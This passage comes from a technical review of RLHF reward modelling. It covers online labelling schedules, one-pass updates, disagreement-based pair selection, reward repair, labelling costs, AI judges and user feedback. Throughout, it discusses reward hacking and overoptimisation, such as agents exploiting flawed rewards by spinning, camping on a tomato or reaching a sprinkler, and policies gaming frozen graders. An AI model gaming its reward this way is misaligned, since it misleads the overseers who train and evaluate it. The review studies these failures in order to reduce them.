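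It is uncertain how far the levelling off applies to large systems. The gold model's scores were correct by definition and, unlike human ratings, were not affected by fatigue, changing standards or persuasive wrong answers. Consistent errors by human raters, like those in the Atari runs, would persist through every round.

### Updating without retraining on everything

Pooling old and new labels takes a lot of computation when there are many rounds. With $n$ new comparisons per round, $k$ rounds of full retraining process $nk(k+1)/2$ comparisons, even with only one pass through the data per round. For 1,000 comparisons per round, that is 10,000 after four rounds but 1.275 million after 50, or 25.5 times the 50,000 labels collected. This matters most to a developer who wants to update the reward model after every small batch.

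Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, propose a way to use each comparison once and then discard it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, $r(x,a)=\phi(x,a)^\top\theta$, where the features can come from the last layer of a language model. For each comparison, let $z_t$ be the difference between the two responses' features, and let $y_t$ be 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Apart from a step that keeps the weights within a set range, the update is

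$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\tilde{\mathcal H}_t^{-1}\big(\sigma(z_t^\top\theta_t)-y_t\big)z_t.$$

The term in brackets is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first response, minus the actual answer. The matrix $\tilde{\mathcal H}_t$ summarises how much information the comparisons so far provide about each combination of features. Suppose its entry for speed is 100, its entry for spinning is 1, and the entries linking the two are zero. The same error then changes the weight on spinning 100 times as much as the weight on speed. The reward model can therefore learn quickly about new behaviour without forgetting what it learned from old comparisons. The time and memory needed for an update do not grow with the number of past comparisons.

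Li and colleagues prove that, if the linear model and Bradley-Terry both hold, the true weights always lie, with high probability, within a known region around the estimate. The region is narrower in directions that the comparisons have tested more. Their error bound is also tighter than earlier bounds for full retraining by a factor of at least $\sqrt\kappa$. Here $\kappa=2+e^\Delta+e^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the largest possible score gap, so a gap of 10 gives a factor of about 148. This factor compares proven bounds, so it doesn't mean that full retraining makes errors 148 times as large. When the learner cannot choose which comparisons it receives, the bound on the final policy also depends on how well those comparisons cover the best policy's behaviour.

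For large models, computing with the full matrix is too expensive, so Li and colleagues approximate it. Their practical version replaces much of the accumulated information with a single number that grows during training, which cannot record separately how well the comparisons have tested each feature. It still performed well with 6,400 randomly chosen comparisons from a public dataset:

| Model supplying the features | Method | Accuracy | Training time |
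|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Standard fitting | 69.5% | 4,876 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B | One-pass updating | 69.0% | 1,456 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard fitting | 67.4% | 4,653 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One-pass updating | 66.8% | 1,312 seconds |

One-pass updating was more than three times as fast, and the differences in accuracy were about as large as the reported variation between runs. But accuracy on an existing dataset doesn't show whether the reward model would stay reliable through 6,000 steps of policy training. The fixed features could be a weakness during that training, because no label can correct an exploit that has the same features as good behaviour. A developer who has discarded the comparisons also can't later remove a careless rater's labels or use the old data to train a larger reward model.

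## How many new labels are needed, and which behaviour to label

The experiments described so far used between 700 comparisons, for a simulated robot, and 1.4 million, for *Llama 2*. Differences in task difficulty explain some of this range, but the number of labels needed also depends on when raters give them, which clips or responses they compare, and how accurate the reward model already is.

### Early budgets and a falling label rate

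Christiano and colleagues used 700 labels for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. A quarter of the robotics labels, and 500 of the Atari labels, described the behaviour of an untrained policy. The rest arrived during training, at a falling rate. After $T$ frames of an Atari game, the rate was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5\times 10^6}{T+5\times 10^6},$$

so it halved over the first 5 million frames and was down to an eleventh of its starting value after 50 million.

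Ibarz and colleagues used the same curve over 50 million training steps, collecting 500 labels at the start and 6,300 later. The number of later labels collected by step $T$ is proportional to $\ln(1+T/(5\times10^6))$. This gives about 53 labels in the first of their 500 training cycles and 5 in the last, or about 1,800 in the first tenth of training and 250 in the last tenth. Training for another 50 million steps would add about 1,700 labels, and each further doubling of the training time would add a similar number.

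Labelling is most frequent early because the policy starts learning from the reward model at once and may not be able to unlearn bad behaviour. In Atari, Christiano and colleagues also guarded against this by training the reward model on the initial labels before the policy began to learn. Later, the policy usually changes more slowly, so a new batch of clips is more like the previous one and improves the reward model less. But the policy still reaches new states, and without new labels the reward model can fail on them, as the frozen reward models did in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. Christiano and colleagues describe their schedule as a balance between having a good reward model from the start and adapting it as the agent meets new states.

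Neither paper compares this schedule with a constant rate and the same total, so the exact curve is a matter of judgement. Some results suggest that timing matters. Progress was irregular for one robot, Hopper, because a contractor did not follow the usual labelling schedule. In Atari, human labels often did only as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that uneven labelling may be part of the reason, since a burst of labels covers only what the policy is doing at the time.

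### Results with fewer labels

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots trained with 700 synthetic labels nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before a reward. The researchers also taught some behaviours for which no reward function existed. A backflip took 900 human labels, running on one leg took 800, and keeping level with other cars in a driving game took about 1,300.

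Ibarz and colleagues reduced their 6,800 labels to 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. When the agent also had expert demonstrations, adding comparisons gave better results than imitation alone in six of the nine games at every number of labels. Without demonstrations, the number of labels had an irregular effect. The table shows game scores from both papers, which used different reinforcement learning algorithms.

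| Game | Ibarz and colleagues, 3,400 labels | Ibarz and colleagues, 6,800 labels | Christiano and colleagues, 3,300 labels | Christiano and colleagues, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

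Twice as many labels sometimes gave a lower score, but this may be due to chance, since each setting had only about three runs. In Beamrider and Enduro, the choice of algorithm mattered far more than the number of labels. In Enduro, Christiano and colleagues' agent rarely passed another car by random exploration, so the synthetic rater had few good clips to prefer.

The same problem was worse in the games where rewards are hardest to find. More labels are of little use if almost every pair shows two failures. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye with any number of labels, and extra labels did not help in Hero. With demonstrations, agents improved in all three games as the number of labels rose. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest label budget beat one with all 6,800 labels but no demonstrations.

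### Continuous labelling of a language model

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured how much feedback a language model needs when labelling is continuous. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, already fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, supplied the labels in place of human raters. It scored two responses and chose one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

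The training set had 200,000 prompts, each used for one comparison, in batches of 64. Asghari and colleagues compared four schemes:

| Scheme | Whose responses the simulated rater compares | When the reward model trains | Which pair gets the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy's | Once, before policy training | Two random responses |
| Periodic | The latest policy's, updated every 400 batches | From scratch on all labels, every 400 batches | Two random responses |
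| Continuous | The current policy's | After every batch | Two of 16 responses, at random |
| Continuous with guided choice | The current policy's | After every batch | The two of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain |

They measured performance as the win rate against the starting policy on 1,000 separate prompts. The guided scheme needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues credit both the continuous updates and the guided choice of pairs, and report that earlier active selection methods gave gains of between two and five times.

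The tenfold figure compares the guided scheme with offline training, so it is weaker evidence about periodic rounds. The periodic scheme uses 25,600 labels in its first 400 batches, before it collects any on a trained policy's responses, so at 20,000 labels it is still the same as the offline scheme. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter periods work better but require more retraining, so the guided scheme's advantage might be smaller against a developer who runs a round every 5,000 labels.

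The schemes differ in how they choose responses as well as in their labels. In all four, the policy learns from its own new responses. Offline training uses random pairs of these responses, while the continuous schemes also pick out the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16. Some of the gain could therefore come from making better use of the reward model's scores, as in the language-model experiments that added new samples without new labels.

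### A small correction that prevents collapse

Continuous training had a problem of its own. In Asghari and colleagues' tests, earlier versions of it improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to a saved policy from before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave a worse final policy. They avoided the collapse by adding a small positive number $\epsilon$ to the training signal. For a response $Y$ compared with $Y'$, the signal becomes

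$$p(Y\succ Y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that the rater prefers $Y$. A positive signal makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the reward model gives one response a 73% chance of beating the other. Without the extra term, the two responses get signals of 0.23 and −0.23, which add up to zero. With $\epsilon=0.01$, they get 0.24 and −0.22, so the pair gets a small net push upwards. This keeps some probability on responses that the policy has just written and the reward model has just judged. It probably helps because it counters the side effect seen earlier with DPO and IPO, in which both responses in a pair can become less likely.

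### Choosing pairs by disagreement

To choose a pair, the guided scheme needs a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each starting from different random weights. Each network adds its own adjustment to the main score, giving 100 estimates for every pair. Part of each network never trains, so the estimates differ until labels bring them closer. The networks add less than 5% to the model's size.

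For each prompt $X$, the policy writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. The scheme sends the rater the pair with the largest variance across the 100 predictions:

$$\arg\max_{Y,Y'}\operatorname{Var}_Z\big[p(Y\succ Y'\mid X,Z)\big],$$

where $Z$ is the number of the network. If every network predicts 50%, the variance is zero. The networks agree that the rater could go either way, and an answer would teach them little. If half of them predict 90% and half 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and the answer will count against one half or the other.

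In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection would sometimes have used a label on the first pair.

The rule could also help when a policy has found an exploit and behaves uniformly. If the racing agent spins in 95% of its clips, only 9.5% of random pairs are mixed, with one clip of spinning and one of ordinary driving. But a set of 16 clips includes at least one of ordinary driving 56% of the time. Suppose half of the networks score spinning at 1.5, half score it at −1, and all score ordinary driving at 0. Their predictions then have a variance of about 0.075 for a mixed pair and zero for two clips of spinning. The rule would therefore pick a mixed pair whenever the set contained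 one, which is nearly six times as often as random selection would.

Like averaging several reward models, the rule does not help with errors that all the networks share. If all 100 networks scored spinning at 1.5, the variance would be zero and the rule would select other behaviour to label. This could well happen, because the networks all take the same internal features of the language model as input and train on the same labels.

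### How far the tenfold gain might carry

A simulated rater provided all the labels in Asghari and colleagues' experiment. It followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the reward models assume the same formula. With human raters, a pair that seems informative from the networks' predictions might just be one that people find hard to judge.

The same simulator also scored the finished policies. If it rates confident wrong answers too highly, a scheme that learns its preferences faster will also learn this error faster, and its win rate will rise. The experiment therefore measures how efficiently each scheme learns what the simulator prefers. A second test with people, or even with a different simulator, would show how much of the improvement is real. Asghari and colleagues also say they do not give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

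Their abstract makes a larger claim, that one million labels with the guided scheme would match one billion labels offline. This thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve to each scheme's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels,

$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each scheme, and extended both curves. The offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as the 200,000 in the training set.

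The projected gain depends heavily on the fitted exponents, because the formula has it growing with $n$ raised to the power $b_{\text{guided}}/b_{\text{offline}}-1$. Going from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold gain at a million requires the ratio of the exponents to be about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.9, the gain at a million labels would be about 340-fold. The formula also assumes that both schemes eventually win every comparison, with no ceiling set by the size of the policy or by errors the reward model cannot correct. The measured gain of more than tenfold is already a large saving.

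### Why disagreement did less in Atari

Earlier attempts to choose pairs by disagreement had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in their ablations it did worse than random choice on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that it did not improve on random choice and slowed the reward model's updates, so they dropped it.

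One likely reason is that there are only three models. If their predictions were normally distributed, a variance estimated from three models would typically be off by about 100% of the true value, compared with about 14% for 100 models. Picking the pairs with the highest estimated variance from a large pool then tends to select pairs on which the three models disagree by chance.

The two studies also differ in what they choose among. Asghari and colleagues choose among responses to one prompt, and every prompt gets a label. In Atari, the rule chooses among clips from anywhere in the game, so it can shift labels away from ordinary play and towards odd situations that hardly affect the score. For example, a reward model's ranking of different car crashes may be very uncertain, but a driver doesn't need that ranking to drive well. Christiano and colleagues say they would ideally choose queries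 by the expected value of the information, which would take this into account, but they leave that to future work.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* raises a similar concern about agents that seek out uncertain states. In its glucose simulation, most ways of giving insulin are bad for the patient. Exploring them may reduce the reward model's uncertainty without showing what good treatment looks like.

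### Repairing a reward function

That paper starts from a reward function that someone has already written. The function may be right about most behaviour and wrong about a few things that a policy can exploit, in which case correcting those few should take fewer labels than learning everything from scratch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the written function $\hat r_{\text{proxy}}$ and learns a correction $g$ from comparisons:

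$$\hat r(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

In each round, a policy trains on the corrected reward, and the rater then compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations. Fitting $g$ uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss plus two penalties. The first discourages any correction to pairs of runs that the written function already ranked correctly. The second discourages raising the preferred run's score in pairs that the function ranked wrongly, so that the correction mostly lowers the rejected run's score. In the racing example, this would lower the 1.5 for spinning and leave the score for ordinary driving unchanged. Both penalties weaken as labels accumulate, in case the written function is wrong in other ways.

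A small example in the paper shows how much the choice of pair can matter. An agent picks one of $n$ actions. The written reward ranks a bad action first and the best action second. The reference policy takes an action that is better than the bad one. One comparison between the agent's policy and the reference policy lowers the bad action's score, and the agent then switches to the best action. With random pairs, only a comparison that includes the bad action helps, and getting one takes $n/2$ comparisons on average, or 500 for 1,000 actions.

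In a second example, the method can get stuck. If the agent's action is already better than the reference policy's, the written function has ranked the pair correctly and the penalty discourages any further change, even if a better action exists.

The experiments covered four simulations with known exploits. In each round, the researchers took the same number of runs from each policy and compared every run of one with every run of the other:

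| Task | Runs from each policy | Comparisons per round | Comparisons in two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato watering in a grid | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Traffic control | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Glucose monitoring | 39 | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | 79 | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better policies than all the alternatives, except in traffic control, where learning from scratch did equally well. Repeating the main comparison with nine random seeds supported this. The method needed few labels compared with the alternatives, but its 12,482 labels are more than twice as many as Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game. The totals are hard to compare because these labels cover long stretches of behaviour instead of clips of a second or two, and they overlap heavily. In one round of the pandemic task, 158 runs supplied all 6,241 comparisons.

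The tomato grid shows why the alternatives needed more labels. One learned a reward from scratch and chose pairs by disagreement among five reward models. After 1,800 comparisons, it had learned to reward the agent for entering any cell with a tomato, so the agent stayed at a single tomato, even though the true reward counts only the first visit. Another started from the same written reward but compared the policy's runs only with each other. That policy kept heading for a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered, so the reward model learned about the tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler but not about the others.

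Contrast between the policies seems to matter more than the quality of the reference policy, since a reference policy with random weights worked about as well as trained ones. Replacing half of the comparisons with pairs from the current policy alone reduced early performance in the grid and the pandemic task, and later performance in glucose monitoring. The mixture eventually produced a better pandemic policy, so comparisons within a policy can still be useful once the worst exploits are gone.

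All the labels were simulated, because collecting so many from experts would have cost too much. In the grid, doubling the scale of the label noise made the results worse. The method also failed in the grid when it started from a randomly generated reward function, so it needs a written reward that is at least partly correct. The retraining test described earlier also limits how long a new policy should train on the repaired reward.

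### Why large differences are expensive to measure

The Bradley-Terry model gives a reason why some comparisons are far more informative than others. The Atari experiments showed that comparisons give little information about the size of a difference. Under the model, when one response is much better than the other, the only evidence about the size of the gap comes from the rare occasions when the rater picks the worse one.

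If the gap is $\Delta$, measuring it with a standard error of $s$ takes about $\kappa/s^2$ comparisons, where $\kappa=2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}$ is the same factor that appeared in the bounds for one-pass updating. For $s=0.5$:

| True gap | How often the rater picks the worse response | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 1 | 27% | 20 |
| 2 | 12% | 38 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 600 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 88,000 |

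Rater error further increases the number of comparisons needed. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, accidental choices of the worse option make the informative ones hard to detect. The number of comparisons needed for a gap of $\Delta$ then grows with $e^{2\Delta}$, so a gap of 10 requires more than 100 million.

The size of a large gap matters when a policy has to choose between two very good responses that people have only compared with poor ones. Suppose the two are 10 and 11 points better than a typical response from the starting policy. Telling them apart by comparing each with typical responses would take tens of thousands of labels. If the rater compares them directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 20 labels would usually be enough to identify it.

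Comparing intermediate responses also works. With ten steps of 1 point each, measuring the full gap of 10 points equally well takes about 200 comparisons per step, or about 2,000 in total instead of 88,000. Labelling a policy's responses as it improves can supply those steps, because each round's responses are somewhat better than the last. A fixed dataset from the starting policy may contain only responses from the lowest steps.

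Collecting labels during training does not guarantee this saving. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* that the number of labels required by all earlier online algorithms grows exponentially with the range of the reward. This is true both of passive methods, which label whatever the policy produces, and of active ones, which deliberately explore. They say the range is a particular problem for questions with objectively correct answers, where preferences are very one-sided. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, is the first with a proven requirement that grows only polynomially with the range. For example, if the range doubles from 5 to 10, a requirement proportional to $e^R$ grows 148-fold, while one proportional to $R^2$ grows fourfold.

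The theory in the paper on reward repair has the older kind of dependence. For a variant of its method, the paper proves that total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly with $\sqrt T$, so halving the average regret per round takes about four times as many rounds. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of a run, that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the features and weights have known limits, and that the learner knows how the environment responds to every action. Even then, the bound contains $\kappa$, calculated for the largest possible gap. The proof also requires extra exploration whenever comparing the two usual policies would be too uninformative. The experiments omit this step because it is intractable with neural-network rewards.

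The practical version of SE-POPO is also simpler than its theory. It adds an exploration bonus to a training objective like that of DPO and runs for three rounds. In the preprint *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), Chen and colleagues report that it used labels more efficiently than methods with and without exploration. They tried five strengths for the bonus and used results on AlpacaEval, a public benchmark, to choose 0.1 for the first round, 0.05 for the second and zero for the third. They tuned XPO, a competing exploration method, in the same way, but plain DPO has no bonus to tune, so a little of the advantage over DPO may come from the tuning. Results on some other benchmarks got worse over the rounds for both SE-POPO and its competitors.

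## What new labels cost and who can supply them

A developer who wants new labels has to pay raters, wait between batches, and use computing power to retrain on each batch. Which of these is the biggest burden depends on what the raters have to judge and how often the developer asks them for more labels.

### Rater time and prices

Labels were cheap in 2017. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about 5 hours and came to about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents a label. A day of training on a rented machine cost about $25. Since computing already cost about as much as feedback, Christiano and colleagues saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further.

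Those clips lasted one or two seconds, but text takes much longer to judge. At 250 words a minute, reading two 1,000-word stories takes eight minutes, so 5,000 comparisons would take about 670 hours. That would cost $4,800 at the same wage, and more if experts did the work.

Recent prices are harder to establish. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He puts a smaller contract at about $500,000 but doesn't say how many comparisons it buys or what raters earn per hour, so readers can't calculate the price of an ordinary or expert comparison from that figure.

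Such a contract might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches, while raters are still learning the task and the instructions are still changing. If a buyer discards 40% of the first two batches and 10% of the other four, each usable label costs 25% more than the contract price per label.

The schedule is also rigid. Lambert says that buyers have to book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and vendors plan their workforces so tightly that a buyer can't always postpone a batch. The data may go stale before a team's training software is ready, and a team whose model isn't improving may have to keep collecting comparisons of responses from a model it doesn't trust.

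### The same labels at once or in five rounds

Suppose a developer buys 50,000 comparisons at $10 each, and raters complete 2,000 per working day. Training the policy costs $5,000, fitting the reward model costs $1,000 per 50,000 comparisons processed, and the two steps together take three days. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the costs divide. If the developer collects the comparisons in five rounds, it refits the reward model to all the labels so far and retrains the policy after every 10,000 comparisons.

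| Plan | Labels | Computing | Idle raters | Total | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One purchase | $500,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $506,000 | 28 |
| Five rounds, raters unpaid between rounds | $500,000 | $28,000 | $0 | $528,000 | 40 |
| Five rounds, raters paid while they wait | $500,000 | $28,000 | $240,000 | $768,000 | 40 |
| Five rounds, raters never stop | $500,000 | $28,000 | $0 | $528,000 | 28 |

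Paying raters to wait costs far more than retraining. The extra $262,000 would buy another 26,200 labels, so five rounds with paid waiting would have to beat a single purchase of about 76,000 labels. A large enough saving in labels would justify the expense, such as the more than tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues measured in simulation.

Raters can avoid idle time by continuing to compare the previous policy's responses while the next policy trains. But 24,000 of the 50,000 labels would then be for responses from a policy one version out of date.

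Computing costs matter more for a large model. If each policy run costs $100,000, buying all the labels at once costs $601,000 in total and buying them in five rounds costs $1,003,000, even if no one is paid for idle time.

### How labels lose value

Changing the policy doesn't make a comparison false, but the comparison may no longer describe anything the policy does. Labels therefore become less useful as training changes the policy, while a six-week pause in training leaves them as useful as before.

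A grader's agreement with an expert can decline quickly during training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories. A second copy of the model graded the stories, and Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for a human expert. The correlation between the grader's scores and the expert's fell during training, and it fell fastest for graders that the policy could exploit easily.

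One grader learned only from the expert's numerical scores. Each batch of new scores on the current policy's stories sharply improved the grader's agreement with the expert, but within 200 training steps the policy was overoptimising again. The expert's scores for the stories also fell, so agreement dropped not only because the stories had become harder to tell apart. When labels go out of date this quickly, a developer who receives them weekly has to pause training until new ones arrive or continue with a grader that no longer works.

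### Labels collected for another model

A developer may also want to reuse a dataset built around someone else's model, but Lambert advises using responses from the same model family as the policy. He cites *RewardBench 2* as evidence that this matters, though that paper's striking results are mostly about a different question.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test of how often reward models pick the right response. They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table leaves out three reward models that did badly on the test. Its last column shows the results of using a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, with no further training.

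| Reward model built from | Preference data | Score on the test | Policy after training | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu mix, with or without Skywork mix | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu | Skywork mix only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu mix, with or without Skywork mix | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models scored highest on the test and were best at picking responses, but a policy trained against them barely improved. A developer choosing by test score would have chosen one of these models. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own model, rather than using the finished reward model.

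The Tulu-based and Llama-based models in the top and bottom rows learned from the same preference data, so the gap between them can't come from whose responses were labelled. The Skywork row is a better test of whether that matters, because its reward models also started from Tulu and only the data differed. Malik and colleagues attribute its lower scores to prompts unlike those used in the policy's training. But the Skywork mix is also smaller, with 80,000 comparisons against 270,000, and the Tulu mix includes responses that Tulu itself wrote. GPT-4o supplied the Tulu labels, so neither row measures how human labels transfer. Bai and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, which gives better evidence that it matters whose responses get labelled.

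A smaller experiment suggests one way a dataset could favour the model that produced it. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model's family higher than other reward models did, and training on the Tulu mix raised the ranking of Tulu's responses further.

### AI judges

A language model can compare two responses in seconds, which removes most of the rater cost and nearly all of the delay. Developers can give it much the same instructions they would give a person. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used both human and language-model annotators, and gave the models the human raters' guidelines and up to eight labelled examples retrieved from a trusted set.

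AI judges' agreement with people varies by task and by judge. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports it as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On suggested improvements to user interfaces, GPT-5.4 reached 0.40 against the majority vote of human raters. It was too generous, with a false positive rate of 43%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for conservative judgements raised kappa to 0.48, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.591. Agreement between human experts averaged 0.724. If both verdicts were equally common, 0.48 would mean agreement on 74% of cases, 0.591 on 80% and 0.724 on 86%.

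The paper treats 0.724 as the ceiling, which puts GPT-5.5 at 82% of human agreement. This probably overstates how well the judge does, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's opinion, so an individual expert would usually agree with the majority more often than with another expert. Kappa also doesn't separate random errors from consistent bias, and only random errors average out over many labels.

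An AI judge whose weights and instructions stay the same is a frozen reward model, however many new responses it labels. Ye and Benton tested such a judge by giving the small grader the expert's instructions and leaving it unchanged. The policy overoptimised against it within a few hundred steps. At its best, the policy improved 8% as much in story writing as one trained directly on up to about 100,000 of the expert's scores. The figure was 39% in a second task, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Even these results relied on the expert to show when to stop training.

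New human labels on the current policy's responses can show that a judge has stopped working, if there are enough of them. A fall in agreement from 80% to 70% is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 labels per check but clear with 400, which cost $4,000 at $10 a label. Since agreement also falls when responses become closer in quality, people should compare the new policy's responses with an older version's as well. If they start to prefer the older version, the judge needs correcting before training continues.

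### Dividing the labels between people and AI

A developer can instead let an AI judge label every pair and send people only the doubtful ones. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first fits a reward model to the AI's labels, then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. People label pairs from the low end of the ranking, where weak agreement or disagreement suggests that the AI made a mistake. The method then retrains the reward model on their labels and on the AI labels it strongly agreed with, since strong agreement suggests an easy case that the AI got right.

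Xu and colleagues report that this matched the accuracy of full human labelling on two existing datasets with only 6% to 7% of the human labels. In the budget above, that would mean about 3,250 human labels instead of 50,000, or $32,500 instead of $500,000. But those datasets were fixed, and a developer who labels a changing policy's responses would need people to check each round.

The method is most likely to miss errors the AI makes consistently. If the AI always prefers the longer answer, the reward model learns to prefer length too, and the two agree strongly on the pairs that need correcting. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people about a sample from the trusted group, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or under 50 pairs in 50,000. The procedure also reverses the AI's labels where the reward model disagrees with them most, without asking anyone.

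*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) uses far fewer human labels, between 32 and 512, alongside 256 to 1,024 from AI judges. It tested 17 judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Its method of selecting labels beat a competing one at all 15 combinations of human and AI label budgets, though by less when there were more AI labels. Combinations with the same ratio of human to AI labels sometimes gave quite different gains, so a share such as 6% is unlikely to suit every project. The small budgets slightly understate the labelling involved, because the experiment drew on 8,575 earlier comparisons that already had both human and AI labels.

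### Written feedback

A comparison shows the reward model which response is better but not why. Ye and Benton tried to get more information from each expert judgement by having the expert write a detailed assessment. In one version, they turned a few assessments into a marking guide for the grader. In the other, they fine-tuned the grader to write similar assessments, collecting new ones on the current policy's responses at regular intervals.

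| Task | Method | Share of the possible improvement | Reduction in expert assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | Marking guide | Up to 35% | 50 times |
| Short stories | Fine-tuning | About 80% | Up to 20 times |
| Short stories | Fine-tuning, more data | 100% | 3 times |
| Research plans | Marking guide | About 35% | 30 times |
| Research plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times |

The marking guide was no better than the unchanged judge on research plans. For stories, it used around 3,000 assessments. Each guide needed only ten examples, and most of the other assessments were used to choose between guides and check for overoptimisation. Fine-tuning was much more effective, and it worked equally well when the grader saw the expert's comments without the scores. The grader that learned from scores alone had as much data as the best fine-tuned one but failed much sooner, so the written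 explanations helped.

Using the grader's uncertainty, or its disagreement with the expert, to choose which stories to assess did not produce better guides than choosing at random. So the large gains Asghari and colleagues got from choosing pairs carefully may not carry over to this kind of feedback.

These experiments used no human feedback, so they don't show how well the graders would agree with a human expert. The savings are measured in assessments, not hours. If a person takes five times as long to write an assessment as to give a score, collecting a tenth as many assessments as scores only halves the time. Even the lighter version of fine-tuning on research plans began with 3,000 assessments, which would take an expert 500 hours at ten minutes each. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

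### Product users

Users of a chat model can supply comparisons for almost nothing. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows users two responses and lets them pick the better one. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that users understand their own questions better than a hired rater would, but have no particular reason to answer carefully. Companies usually check raters by slipping in questions with known answers, which they can't do when users write the questions.

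Their solution is to take the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. If $\mu$ is how often careful users prefer the stronger model and $\eta$ is a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, then

$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model})=\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $\mu=0.7$, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, while a careless user picks it 50% of the time. The company estimates each user's attentiveness from past choices and keeps the labels from users who score well. Cai and Li report that this filtering improves the models trained on the data.

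It takes many choices to judge a user. If the company keeps users who pick the stronger model at least 13 times out of 20, it will keep about 13% of the careless users and reject about 23% of the fully attentive ones. With 100 choices and a cut-off of 60, both error rates fall to 3% or less, but perhaps few users will make that many choices before the models change.

The company also needs to learn $\mu$ from another source, because an attentive user with $\mu=0.6$ and a largely careless user with $\mu=1$ and $\eta=0.2$ both pick the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of examples. With 30 examples and a true value of 0.7, the estimate would typically be off by about 8 percentage points, which is a large error when careful and careless users differ by only 20 points.

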